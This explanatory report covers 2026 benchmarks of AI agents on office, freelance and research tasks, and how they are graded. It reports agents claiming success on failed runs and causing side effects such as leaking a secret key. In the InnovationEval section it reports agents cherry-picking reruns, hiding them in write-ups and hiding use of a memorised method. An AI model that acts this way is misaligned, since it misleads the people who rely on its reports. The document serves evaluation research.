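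OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 41.4% by September. Google's Gemini 4 models rank first in every area on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, which now includes Claude Fable 5.2.

| Area | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | 68% |
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Carbon | 64% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Argon | 58% |
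| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46% |
| Human resources | Gemini 4 Argon | 39% |

A company that used the best model in each area would complete about 56% of the tasks, so no single model does better than that. This is still a very large improvement in about seven months. Because the designers chose obstacles that the models of early 2026 could not handle, the scores measure progress better than they measure the share of ordinary office work that agents can do. Ho's publishing task had no deliberately added obstacles, but the agents still failed it because they had to work through web pages.

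Using files and APIs might well have made his task easier. An agent with a terminal can create a branch and a Markdown file on GitHub without clicking anything. But direct access can also cause errors. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 edited a spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 worked mostly through the graphical interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but missed an approval.

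The agents' reports were a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. Shepard and Salimans found that Opus declared success in 72% of its failed runs, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%. Sometimes an agent processed only part of a list and then summarised the work as if it had finished. A user who checks the work only when the agent mentions a problem would miss most of these failures.

### Checking what the agent left behind

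AutomationBench therefore ignores the agent's reply and checks the final state of the applications against a list of conditions. In an example from Zapier, a company has just closed a deal with Meridian Corp, and the agent has to mark the deal as won and notify the right team. Three customers have similar names. A spreadsheet contains old and new values for both the exchange rate and the customer tier, and an email in the inbox explains which team handles each tier. An urgent support case is attached to the customer's parent company.

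The scoring program checks six conditions. Three concern what should have happened:

- the right deal is marked as won;
- the executive team has an email with the correct tier and the amount of $156,000;
- the support team has an email with the same details.

The other three conditions require that the agent sent no notice to the sales vice-presidents, the small-business team or the general sales team. Without them, an agent could pass by emailing everyone in the company. They also help explain a failure, because a notice to the vice-presidents suggests that the agent used the old customer tier.

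Such checks find only the side effects that somebody thought of. If the agent also deleted an unrelated contact, all six conditions would still hold. A stricter method is to save a copy of all the data before the run, compare it with the data afterwards, and treat any change outside a permitted list as a failure. This takes more work to set up because real applications also change some data on their own, such as the time of the last login.

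The XLANG researchers added separate checks for side effects to some of their tasks and found harm that an ordinary score would have missed. One agent uploaded a project to the code-hosting site GitLab along with a file containing a secret access key. The same thing could happen to someone who lets an agent upload articles to a website's repository. Another agent saw that a computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk.

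Newer models appear to be more careful. OpenAI has an internal test of computer tasks that it selected because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% on it, where lower is better, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5. An additional automatic review of the agent's actions reduced Sol's figure to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. Because of how the tasks were selected, the rates in ordinary work should be lower, but the test doesn't measure how much lower.

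For Ho's task, the list of conditions could be short. The text on both sites should match the Google Doc, and the footnotes should match it in number, wording and position. Every table and image should be there. No other article should have changed, and no email should have gone out before somebody approved it. A program can check nearly all of this, though a person would still have to look at the layout.

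### Practising the irreversible step

In OSWorld 2.0, the XLANG researchers already let agents take irreversible actions, such as sending a message or submitting a claim, on copies of websites. They host all 31 sites themselves, including an email service, a bank and a team chat, so these actions don't affect anyone and each run can start from the same state. Live sites would also change their layout over time and block some automated visitors.

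Repeating the publishing task safely would require a copy of the Google Doc, a private copy of the website's repository, and a separate Substack newsletter whose only subscribers are a few of the tester's own addresses. In half of the runs, the tester would tell the agent to stop at the preview, and the test inboxes should stay empty. In the other half, the tester would tell it to publish, and each inbox should receive exactly one email. An agent that never publishes would pass only the first half.

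The tester could also plant a fault in some of the documents, such as a footnote number with no footnote. A careful agent would ask about it or leave the post as a draft. If the agent publishes anyway or invents a footnote, the tester has reproduced Ho's problem without sending anything to real readers.

Repetition matters more here than in most tests because a rare mistake can do serious harm. If an agent sends nothing by mistake in *n* independent runs, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. A hundred clean runs put the rate below about 3%. For a newsletter with ten thousand readers, a more sensible limit might be one mistake in a thousand runs, but testing that would take about 3,000 clean runs, which nobody could do on a live newsletter.

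But the copy lacks the real site's pop-ups, layout changes and login problems, which can trip up agents. The XLANG researchers warn that agents may over time learn to exploit peculiarities of the simulated sites. An agent might also recognize a newsletter with five subscribers as a test and behave differently. Good results on a copy therefore justify trying the agent on the real accounts, but only with its permission to publish switched off.

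An agent could be useful long before anyone trusts it to publish on its own. Both platforms keep the work private until the last step, so a person can let the agent prepare everything, then compare the previews with the original and publish the article himself. If the comparison takes 20 minutes and doing the whole job by hand takes two hours, this saves the person time on average as long as the agent gets more than one article in six right. The person has to read every footnote, though, because ChatGPT got only the main text right in Ho's test.

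## Grading by checklist and by client acceptance

A program can compare a published post with its source, but it can't determine whether a logo suits a client or an article is worth sending to subscribers. To grade such work, testers use a checklist or ask a person whether it is good enough. The details of a checklist can change the score almost as much as the choice between the two methods.

### Five tasks under several rules

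Suppose an agent attempts five tasks with ten criteria each, and meets 7, 8, 6, 9 and 10 of them. Its checklist score is 80%, because it met 40 of the 50 criteria. If the client accepts only work that meets every criterion, its acceptance rate is 20%, because the client can use the work from only one of the five tasks without redoing part of it.

The 80% score weights all criteria equally, though they are rarely equally important. If two criteria in each task are essential, such as the correct total in a budget, and count four points each, while the other eight count one point each, a task is worth 16 points. For the same number of criteria met, the agent's average score would then be 88% if it missed only minor criteria and 61% if it missed as many essential ones as possible.

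Designers can also link criteria into chains and give credit for a chain only if the agent meets every criterion in it. In a budgeting task, one chain might require the agent to choose the right price list, convert the currency and reach the right total. An agent that reaches the right total by luck from the wrong price list gets no credit for that chain. The score depends on how long the chains are and on whether the agent's mistakes are concentrated in a few chains or spread across many.

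| Rule | Score for the same five tasks |
|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 80% |
| Weighted, only minor criteria missed | 88% |
| Weighted, essential criteria missed first | 61% |
| Five chains of two criteria per task | 60–76% |
| Two chains of five criteria per task | 30–60% |
| All ten criteria required | 20% |

Even the strictest grading rule can give a different result from the client's decision. An editor might accept an article that misses one minor criterion, which would double the acceptance rate in this example to 40%. The editor might also reject an article that meets all ten criteria because it is dull, if the checklist doesn't cover dullness. This is why Hong and colleagues gave their verdict on the deliverables separately from their finding that the best models met 65% of Epoch's criteria.

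### JobBench

In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) used chained criteria to grade 130 tasks from 35 occupations. Unusually, they looked for tasks that people want to hand over. They used WorkBank, a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like AI to take over the duties of their own occupation. The researchers kept occupations with an average above 3 and gave priority to those with the highest total wages. Within each, they used only duties that also scored above 3 and that an agent could do on a computer.

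Reporters, for example, would most like to delegate checking facts against reference material. GDPval's task for reporters is to edit a story from a ready-made packet of sources. In the JobBench task, the agent must compare water-quality data, federal guidance and surveillance data from several years, verify which readings exceed the legal thresholds, identify the communities at high risk and assemble material for an article.

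Li and colleagues hope that this choice of tasks will steer developers towards helping workers rather than replacing them. The choice makes the score more relevant to workers who wonder what they could stop doing, but it can't determine what employers do with the result. A newspaper with an agent that checks facts well could still employ fewer fact-checkers.

Domain experts recruited through Prolific and Upwork drafted the tasks, and AI helped expand the drafts into full packages of instructions, files and criteria. Tasks have about four files on average and up to fifteen, and some of the files contradict each other. Half of the tasks form an easy set that requires no web search. In the harder main set, about half of the files are real public records, and the rest are synthetic.

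A task has 35.6 criteria on average, each of which the agent either meets or doesn't. If chain *r* has weight *w*ᵣ, and *z*ᵣ is 1 when the agent meets every criterion in the chain and 0 otherwise, the score for the task is

*s* = Σ *w*ᵣ*z*ᵣ / Σ *w*ᵣ.

The overall result is the average of *s* over all tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, came first on the main set with 45.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex with 42.7%. No model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19%. Opus 4.7 did best in arts and media occupations (64.2%) and worst in management (38.8%). These models date from the first half of 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

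The harness made a moderate difference. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9% in Codex, and 34.6% and 33.1% in two harnesses from other developers. But Opus 4.6 did equally well in Claude Code and in one of those two harnesses.

Opus 4.7's JobBench score of 45.9% is neither the share of tasks it finished nor the share of criteria it met. An agent can earn part of the credit on every task without completing any. If every chain had three criteria and an agent met each one 77% of the time, independently of the others, it would score about 46%. A JobBench score of 46% could therefore represent better work than a score of 65% on a plain checklist.

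To check that the criteria were achievable, Li and colleagues also ran several agents on each task many times and kept the task only if the runs together passed more than 90% of its chains. In the finished benchmark, 95.4% of the chains were passed by at least one run. This screening removes many faulty criteria, but it also removes tasks with large parts that no agent could do. JobBench scores may therefore overstate how well agents would do on everything that workers want to delegate.

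Nearly every part of these tasks (95.4%) was completed by some agent on some attempt, but even the best agent earned less than half of the credit (45.9%) in an ordinary run. The lower figure is closer to what a worker who delegates a task would get, since they usually get one attempt from one agent.

### How the Remote Labor Index collected its projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tried checklists for *Remote Labor Index* and gave them up. In early trials, a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Instead, they had people judge whether a client would accept the work as a whole.

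The researchers, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, began with the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. They left out categories that require physical labour, take a long time to evaluate (such as improving a site's position in search results), or produce results a grader can't easily inspect in a browser. For each of the 43 remaining categories, they posted a job offering to buy samples of past work.

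The researchers recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork and earned about $23,000 there. The freelancers sold them 550 projects for an average of $41 each. For each project, the freelancers provided the client's brief, the input files and the finished work, and reported how long it had taken and what it had cost. The researchers then removed projects that had missing material, required talking to the client or used file formats they could not display. They added a few commissioned pieces and some work they had found online, with the creators' permission.

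The final 240 projects cover 23 categories, including architecture, animation, jewellery design, audio production and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000. All 240 together cost $143,991. The researchers published ten and keep the rest private so that developers cannot train on them.

### Judging whether a client would accept the work

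A grader reads the brief, looks through the input files and compares the AI's deliverable with the professional's. He then gives the AI's work one of three ratings, along with a written reason:

1. It doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the professional's work, or its quality is much lower, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
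3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall than the professional's work.

Three graders rate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The *automation rate* is the share of projects that get a 2 or a 3. Graders have up to 20 minutes and take 11.4 minutes on average. Mazeika and colleagues tell them to think as a reasonable client would, so personal taste matters less.

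The scale has no clear score for work that is worse than the professional's but still acceptable. About half of GPT-5's losing deliverables in GDPval were of this kind. If graders of the Remote Labor Index give such work a 1, the automation rate understates how often a client would accept what the AI produced. The scale also does not account for price, and a client might accept slightly worse work at a much lower price.

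The score a second professional would get is also uncertain. The human deliverable automatically passes because it is the standard, but another freelancer with the same brief would presumably fall short of it on some projects, as some human fixes did in METR's study of code. An agent as good as a typical freelancer might therefore score well below 100%.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This sounds reassuring, but nearly all the early deliverables were failures, and graders who reject almost everything will agree most of the time even if they pick the exceptions at random. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree on

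0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94.2%

of them. The figure therefore reveals little about whether the graders could tell a borderline success from a borderline failure. It would be much more informative today, because two graders who each accepted a random 40% would agree on only 52%. Mazeika and colleagues themselves expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

The majority vote matters more than the agreement figure. Suppose 3% of deliverables are acceptable and each grader misjudges 3% of both good and bad deliverables. Half of the deliverables that a single grader accepts would then be bad. If three graders voted independently and the majority decided, about 8% of the accepted deliverables would be bad. The researchers also rechecked every deliverable that graders had marked as a success, which should have removed some of the remaining mistakes.

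### The first results and two ways to count them

Manus, the best agent in October 2025, completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed five, GPT-5 completed four, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed two.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons for about 400 verdicts into four types of fault. One deliverable can have several.

| Fault | Share of deliverables |
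|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Many of these faults were obvious. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and a house looked different from one view to the next. Agents often failed to check their own work, especially when this meant watching, listening or using a program interactively. The few successes included logos, reports, interactive charts and sound effects for a video game.

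The ranking changes if one counts money instead of projects. GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but "earned" more, $1,180 against $858. The six projects Manus completed had cost their clients $1,720, only 1.2% of the total for all projects, so most were cheap.

Mazeika and colleagues also calculate what they call "autoflation", the fall in the price of all the projects together if a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable option for each. If *H* is the price of the human work and *A* that of the cheapest acceptable AI work, which counts as infinite when there is none, autoflation is

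1 − Σ min(*H*, *A*) / Σ *H*.

If two projects cost $200 and $800, and an AI can do only the cheaper one, for $10, the automation rate is 50% but autoflation is 19%. Even the 19% overstates the savings, because it assumes that the buyer knows in advance which projects the AI will complete. A real buyer would also pay for the failed attempts and for someone to identify them.

### From 4% to 41% in 2026

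In June, Dunham (2026) reported in *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* that the best agent completed less than 5% of the professional projects in the Remote Labor Index, a Scale AI benchmark then about eight months old. The leader was Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Cowork product, which completed ten projects, or 4.17%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the benchmark, told Dunham that agents could do parts of a project but could not reliably finish it. She advised companies to use agents to speed up work that a person still reviews.

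The claim that progress had almost stopped was soon out of date. In July, the top three models on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's official ranking, were all new. Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 had completed 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 had completed 6.3%.

Part of this jump came from better test conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent now had a Linux desktop with more than thirty professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when needed. The spending limit rose from $30 per project to $50, and to $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The researchers also added a second agent as a critic, which opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it had no more objections or the money ran out.

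The three new models had nearly the same set-up, so comparing them with each other is more informative about the models than comparing them with older scores. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, but it also had a larger budget, so even this comparison is imperfect. If Fable 5 had used its whole budget on every project, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950, more than the average of $633 that clients paid a professional. The actual cost was lower because most projects did not use the whole budget.

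Fable 5's score also changed slightly after it was first published. *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives it as 16.1%, based on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. If the model had failed all 22 missing projects, it would still have scored 14.6%, far ahead of the others.

By late October, Scale Labs ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra second with 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 third with 17.92%. Opus led Astra by one project. Treating the projects as a random sample of such work gives each score a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the order of the three is uncertain.

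Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then almost doubled the record. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites a score of 41.3% from Anthropic's comparison of the model with its rivals. That is 99 of 240 projects, compared with six a year earlier, and the difference from the October leaders is far too large to be chance. The model still fails most of the projects, but a benchmark on which agents scored close to zero for its first eight months is now much closer to being useful for telling strong models apart.

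Project length does not seem to be the main obstacle. The Center for AI Safety found that the models it tested in July succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken people longer. The MIT group found much the same on ordinary office tasks. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a professional hours. But they could not transcribe music or try out a game in real time, which skilled people do quickly.

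### Where a checklist and a client disagree

One project in the July test shows why the researchers preferred to judge the work as a whole. A client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than those of earlier models, but on closer inspection the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. A jeweller would reject the design for this, yet it could easily have earned full marks on a checklist based on the brief, which didn't mention prongs.

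A checklist works better when a requirement is exact and easy to overlook. Sehwag gave the example of an attractive window design with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for. A grader with eleven minutes might forget to measure the drawing, but he has to check the width if it is a listed criterion. Developers can also see from a checklist what went wrong, whereas a rating of 1 could mean an empty file or an otherwise excellent plan with one wrong wall. The written reasons for the rating recover some of this information.

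Some projects have no exact requirements to check. Sehwag noted that graders sometimes preferred AI logos to human ones, partly, he thought, because such work is subjective. Success on a logo is therefore weaker evidence than success on a floor plan that must match the client's measurements, even though each counts as one project.

### What AI graders can and cannot replace

Human grading is slow. If three people each spend 11.4 minutes on each of 240 projects, grading one agent takes them about 137 hours in total. JobBench instead uses an AI grader, Grok 4.1 Fast, which costs $1.50 to $2 for a full run.

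Li and colleagues checked this grader against a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, which costs about twenty times as much. The two gave scores within 0.7% of each other. This is good evidence that the cheaper model can replace the expensive one, but weaker evidence that either is right, since both could make the same mistakes. Two graders can also reach the same average while disagreeing about many individual chains. Comparing their scores with those of human experts on each chain would settle both points.

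JobBench's criteria suit an AI grader. Each one refers to a number, a fact or a documented judgement that the grader can look up without context from outside the criterion. Li and colleagues found that ambiguous wording was the main reason AI graders disagreed about the same answer, so they required every criterion to name exactly what it was about.

The Center for AI Safety tried to automate the much harder task of judging whether a client would accept the work. Its AI judge, an agent, opened both deliverables in real programs and inspected them. The researchers adjusted the judge's strictness on four older models until it accepted about 3% of their work, as the human graders had. They then used it to grade two models it had not been adjusted on.

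| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models (used for adjustment) | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, these rates mean that people accepted 15 projects and the judge accepted 43. Even if the judge's 43 included all 15, at least 28 of its acceptances were wrong. A user who relied on the judge to identify finished work would get unacceptable work about two times in three.

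The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be perfect), so a developer could use it to check whether a new version is better than the last. It was much worse at measuring the size of the difference. People accepted a third more of Opus 4.8's work than of GPT-5.5's, but the judge accepted only 5% more. Dividing the judge's scores by a fixed number would not correct them, because it overestimated acceptance by a factor of about 2.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 for Opus 4.8, and did not overestimate it for the older models.

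The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because it has the same weaknesses as the agents it grades. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and deliver a realistic image of it. Its 3D model was crude and had no textures, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A grader has to open the 3D file and look at the geometry to discover this, and current agents are not good at operating 3D software.

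The critic may have made the AI judge's grades a less reliable guide to what clients would accept. The newer models revised their work until the critic, another AI agent, was satisfied with it, which the older models probably had not done. This revision removes the faults an AI reviewer notices and leaves the ones it misses, so a similar AI judge would find fewer faults even where a client would find just as many. The researchers could test this by having the judge grade work from the same model with and without the critic.

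The critic is still useful, since the Center for AI Safety found that it improved the results. It can catch some faults before delivery even if it misses others, but it is much less useful for deciding whether any faults remain. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other, but its task was the easier one of choosing the better of two deliverables.

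### One expert's verdict

Ho judged the results of his test at Epoch himself, without a checklist or a panel. He would be using them, so his decision was what the test was supposed to predict. He also knew requirements that nobody had written down, and he could reject an article for a fault that nobody had expected. An expert can grade this way in an afternoon, without first spending weeks on criteria.

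But another expert might have decided differently, as GDPval's graders often did. Someone who repeats the test a year later may have become stricter or more lenient without noticing, and will then mistake the shift in his standards for a change in the models.

These objections matter more for some results than for others. If the tool gives wrong figures or the footnotes are false, any competent colleague would reject the work, and a second opinion adds little. It is less certain that another colleague would have joined Ho in rejecting the newsletter article, which had many small faults. As models improve, more of their work will have only small faults, so a single verdict will become less reliable as the results become more interesting.

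Before seeing any results, the expert can list the few faults that would make the work unusable, and afterwards record how many minutes of repair each deliverable would need to be acceptable. A deliverable that needs five minutes of repair and one that needs five hours both count as rejected, but the first may already save time.

The tester can also include some of colleagues' finished work, with the names removed, and use the acceptance rate for that work to adjust the model's acceptance rate, as METR did with human-written fixes. Having a second expert judge the same deliverables without knowing the first verdict would show how much the result depends on one person's taste.

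## Epoch's eleven tasks and an end-to-end research project

Ho's test had three tasks and one judge. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues published a larger version, the Epoch Automation Reports, in which six models attempted eleven tasks that people at Epoch do regularly. Each deliverable got a score on a rubric, but to pass, it still had to meet the standard Epoch applies to its employees.

### The October test

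The tasks cover five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. The reports and data tools resemble two of Ho's tasks. Agents did worst at publishing in February, but none of the five areas covers it, so the October results don't show whether agents have improved at it.

According to Mantell and Stewart, each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. A real new employee could ask a colleague what a request means and would get comments on a first draft, so the models worked under harsher conditions.

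A model that scores 100% on a task meets every criterion Epoch would use to judge an employee's work, and Epoch would then be willing to automate the task.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of about 65% each. They did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. When planning research, models could propose promising directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

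The *open-weight* models in the test, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model is about six to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Mantell and Stewart. The lag in office work may be different, but a company that must run models in-house for confidentiality probably won't match the results of the best closed models.

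Hong and colleagues judged that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the work. Eleven failures in a row are good evidence that a model can't do most tasks of this kind, but they don't rule out that it can do some. If a model could do a share *q* of such tasks acceptably, the probability that it would fail eleven randomly chosen ones is

(1 − *q*)^11.

The chance of failing all eleven tasks falls below 5% only when *q* is above about 24%. A model that could do a fifth of Epoch's work would still fail all of them about 9% of the time.

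### A cluttered graphic and a spoiled experiment

One task was to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many of its earlier graphics as examples. Fable 5.1's graph had so much information in it that it didn't communicate anything effectively. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

A fault like this may lose a model only a few points on a rubric. The data can be complete, the labels correct, and each extra note useful on its own, so the only problem is having all of them at once. The fault is also awkward to repair, because an editor who wants to remove half of the elements has to decide which half, and that is a large part of the designer's job. The examples may not have helped much with this decision either, because a finished graphic doesn't show what the designer cut.

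The other case is a scientific mistake. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the tokens each model could use so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Such a limit can make equally capable models appear to differ. Suppose two models would each solve 70% of the questions if they had enough tokens. One reasons at length and runs out of tokens in 40% of its runs, while the other is brief and runs out in only 4%. With the same number of runs from each model, 22% of all runs return no answer. If the experimenter counts these as wrong answers, and the affected questions are no harder than the rest, the model that reasons at length appears to solve 42% of the questions and the brief one 67%.

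Researchers usually catch this by checking how the empty runs ended and repeating a few with a higher limit. METR does something similar when it tests agents. Astra only had to change one number, but that would mean rerunning the experiment and writing a new conclusion for the report. Its code and graphs could still be good and earn their points on a rubric.

Hong and colleagues think such outputs can still be helpful, as long as a person finds and fixes each mistake. This is harder for the experiment than for the graphic. Anyone who looks at the graphic can see that it is cluttered, but a manager who reads only the experiment's summary would believe the false finding.

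### From points on a rubric to accepted work

A model's average rubric score is a poor guide to how soon Epoch will start accepting its work. Suppose a task has ten criteria, Epoch accepts a deliverable only if it meets all ten, and the model is equally likely to meet each one, independently of the others.

| Criteria met on average | Deliverables accepted |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
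| 99% | 90% |

Going from 65% to 80% hardly changes what the office can use, but going from 80% to 95% changes it a great deal. The actual figures would differ, because real mistakes are not independent and some tasks are much easier than others. Still, a model can clearly improve for quite a while before an employer notices any benefit. Hong and colleagues offer this as a possible reason AI's economic impact has lagged behind its benchmark scores, and they expect a larger impact as more tasks reach the threshold.

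The test originally included making a basic chart, but Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable one in a single try most of the time. Hong and colleagues removed the task, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. Somebody presumably still has to check the charts, since some may be bad, but checking a simple chart is much quicker than making one.

Removing the task also lowered the results. If it had stayed as a twelfth task with equal weight and a perfect score, the leader would have averaged 68% instead of 65% and passed one task instead of none. The difference is small so far. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks that models master and adding harder ones, the average could stay near 65% for years while AI takes over more and more office work. The number of tasks Epoch has handed over to AI would then be a better measure of progress than the score.

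### The November repeat

In November, Hong tested six models on Epoch's tasks again, this time including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 166 in October, and GPT-6 Astra had scored 169.

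Part of the explanation is that the index and the employee standard measure progress differently. The index rises with every improvement on the benchmarks behind it. The standard is a threshold, so a model can produce a much better research report than its predecessor and still fail because of one unsupported claim. In the October results, Fable 5.1 roughly tied with Astra on Epoch's tasks despite scoring three points lower on the index, which already showed that a few points need not matter much for office work.

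A new model can also improve mostly at work that an office like Epoch rarely does. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers Fable 5.2 hardly better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes and prefers Opus for editing. Anthropic recommends Opus for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects in coding, finance and the sciences. Opus remains ahead on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase.

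Mowshowitz notes that both of these benchmarks rely on a judge to evaluate the deliverable instead of fully objective scoring. People also judge the deliverables in the Remote Labor Index, where Mowshowitz considers Fable 5.2's gain large and important, so newer models' improvement doesn't seem limited to tasks where a program can check the answer. Differences in improvement between benchmarks may have more to do with the kind of work, or with the preferences of AI judges, than with whether there is a judge.

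### InnovationEval

Each of Epoch's eleven tasks covers part of somebody's job. Epoch has also tested whether AI can carry out a whole machine learning research project, from the first idea to the final write-up. Owen and Bye (2026) report early results from this test, InnovationEval, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

The agent has to invent a new technique for *post-training*, the stage in which developers refine a model already trained on a large body of text. It thinks of ideas, implements them, trains models, analyses the results and tries again until it succeeds or gives up. Owen and Bye then compare its best method with one from a recent paper that the agent has never seen. For this first version they chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

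Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors (GPUs), worth thousands of dollars, and a strong existing method to beat. They had no internet access, so they could not look up the paper. The result is the share of the human method's gain that the agent achieves,

(*S*_agent − *S*_baseline) / (*S*_SDPO − *S*_baseline),

where *S* is the score of a model trained with each method. If the baseline scored 50 points and SDPO 60, for example, an agent whose method scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the gain.

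Sol improved on the baseline, apparently by copying earlier methods that it had access to, while Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training significantly slower, and the baseline could also have improved with the extra time. Sol had also raised its score by means that Owen and Bye considered out of scope. When they excluded those means and compared scores after similar training times, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

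*ResearchGym* (2026) had already tested agents by withholding a paper's central method. It draws its tasks from prominent 2025 conference papers on subjects such as tokenization and reinforcement learning, and gives the agent each paper's data, baselines and scoring programs. Each task runs on a single GPU for up to 24 hours. InnovationEval allowed 125 times as much computing, which makes it a better test of a serious research project but limits how many projects Epoch can include.

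So far it has included one, and choosing SDPO sets a high standard for the agents. Researchers mostly publish ideas that worked. Many others have probably used just as much computing on ideas that failed, so an ordinary researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fall well short of SDPO. For this reason, *ResearchGym* treats the published solution as a soft upper bound. The 15% measures how far Sol was from one successful human project. Comparing Sol with a typical researcher would require giving several people the same task and computing budget, and counting those who failed.

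Sol and Fable 5 are also no longer the newest models. Owen and Bye emphasise that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than those available a year ago.

### Inflated claims

Both agents reported better results than they had achieved. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the ones with the highest scores.

This works because training involves chance, so two runs of the same method rarely get the same score. If the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the mean. On the invented scale above, a method that does nothing would then appear to achieve 15% of the human method's gain. Fixing the number of runs in advance and reporting the average of all of them avoids this problem.

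The transcripts show that both agents recognised the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model from different points in its training). In its write-up, Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the measurements, while Sol did not mention them in its own.

The agents also exaggerated how new their methods were in the write-ups. They described in detail mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged existing work, even where their own reasoning showed that they had built on it. The write-ups would have given readers a false impression, although Owen and Bye note that they weren't directly untrue.

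Owen and Bye think the agents were probably exploiting the scoring, but they leave open how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In each case, a person has to check every result before using the research. Checking a figure in an article takes minutes, but confirming that a training method works may require running the training again. Access to the transcripts helps a great deal, since they revealed the reruns that one write-up left out.

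Astra's spoiled pilot experiment also ended in a false finding, but the problem was different from the one in InnovationEval. According to Hong and colleagues, the model mistook a flaw in the set-up for a result. A reviewer could have found the flaw from the data alone. In InnovationEval, the reported scores were real, and only the history of how the agent got them showed that they meant little.

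### Agents that knew the method

A failure on a whole project doesn't show which part went wrong. The agent may have lacked a good idea, or it may have had one and failed to make it work. A tester can distinguish these cases by supplying the idea, much as someone testing an agent on a newsletter could supply a correct chart before asking for the article.

Epoch got part of this comparison by accident, because two models released while it was finishing the write-up, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, showed signs of having memorised the SDPO paper. They no longer had to invent anything, but neither fully solved the task. Astra got the highest score by reimplementing part of SDPO. It never mentioned the method in its account, although it had searched the provided code for the word "SDPO". Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented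 a different change as its main innovation, though that change contributed little to its score.

In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but it still did not match the original result. They conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

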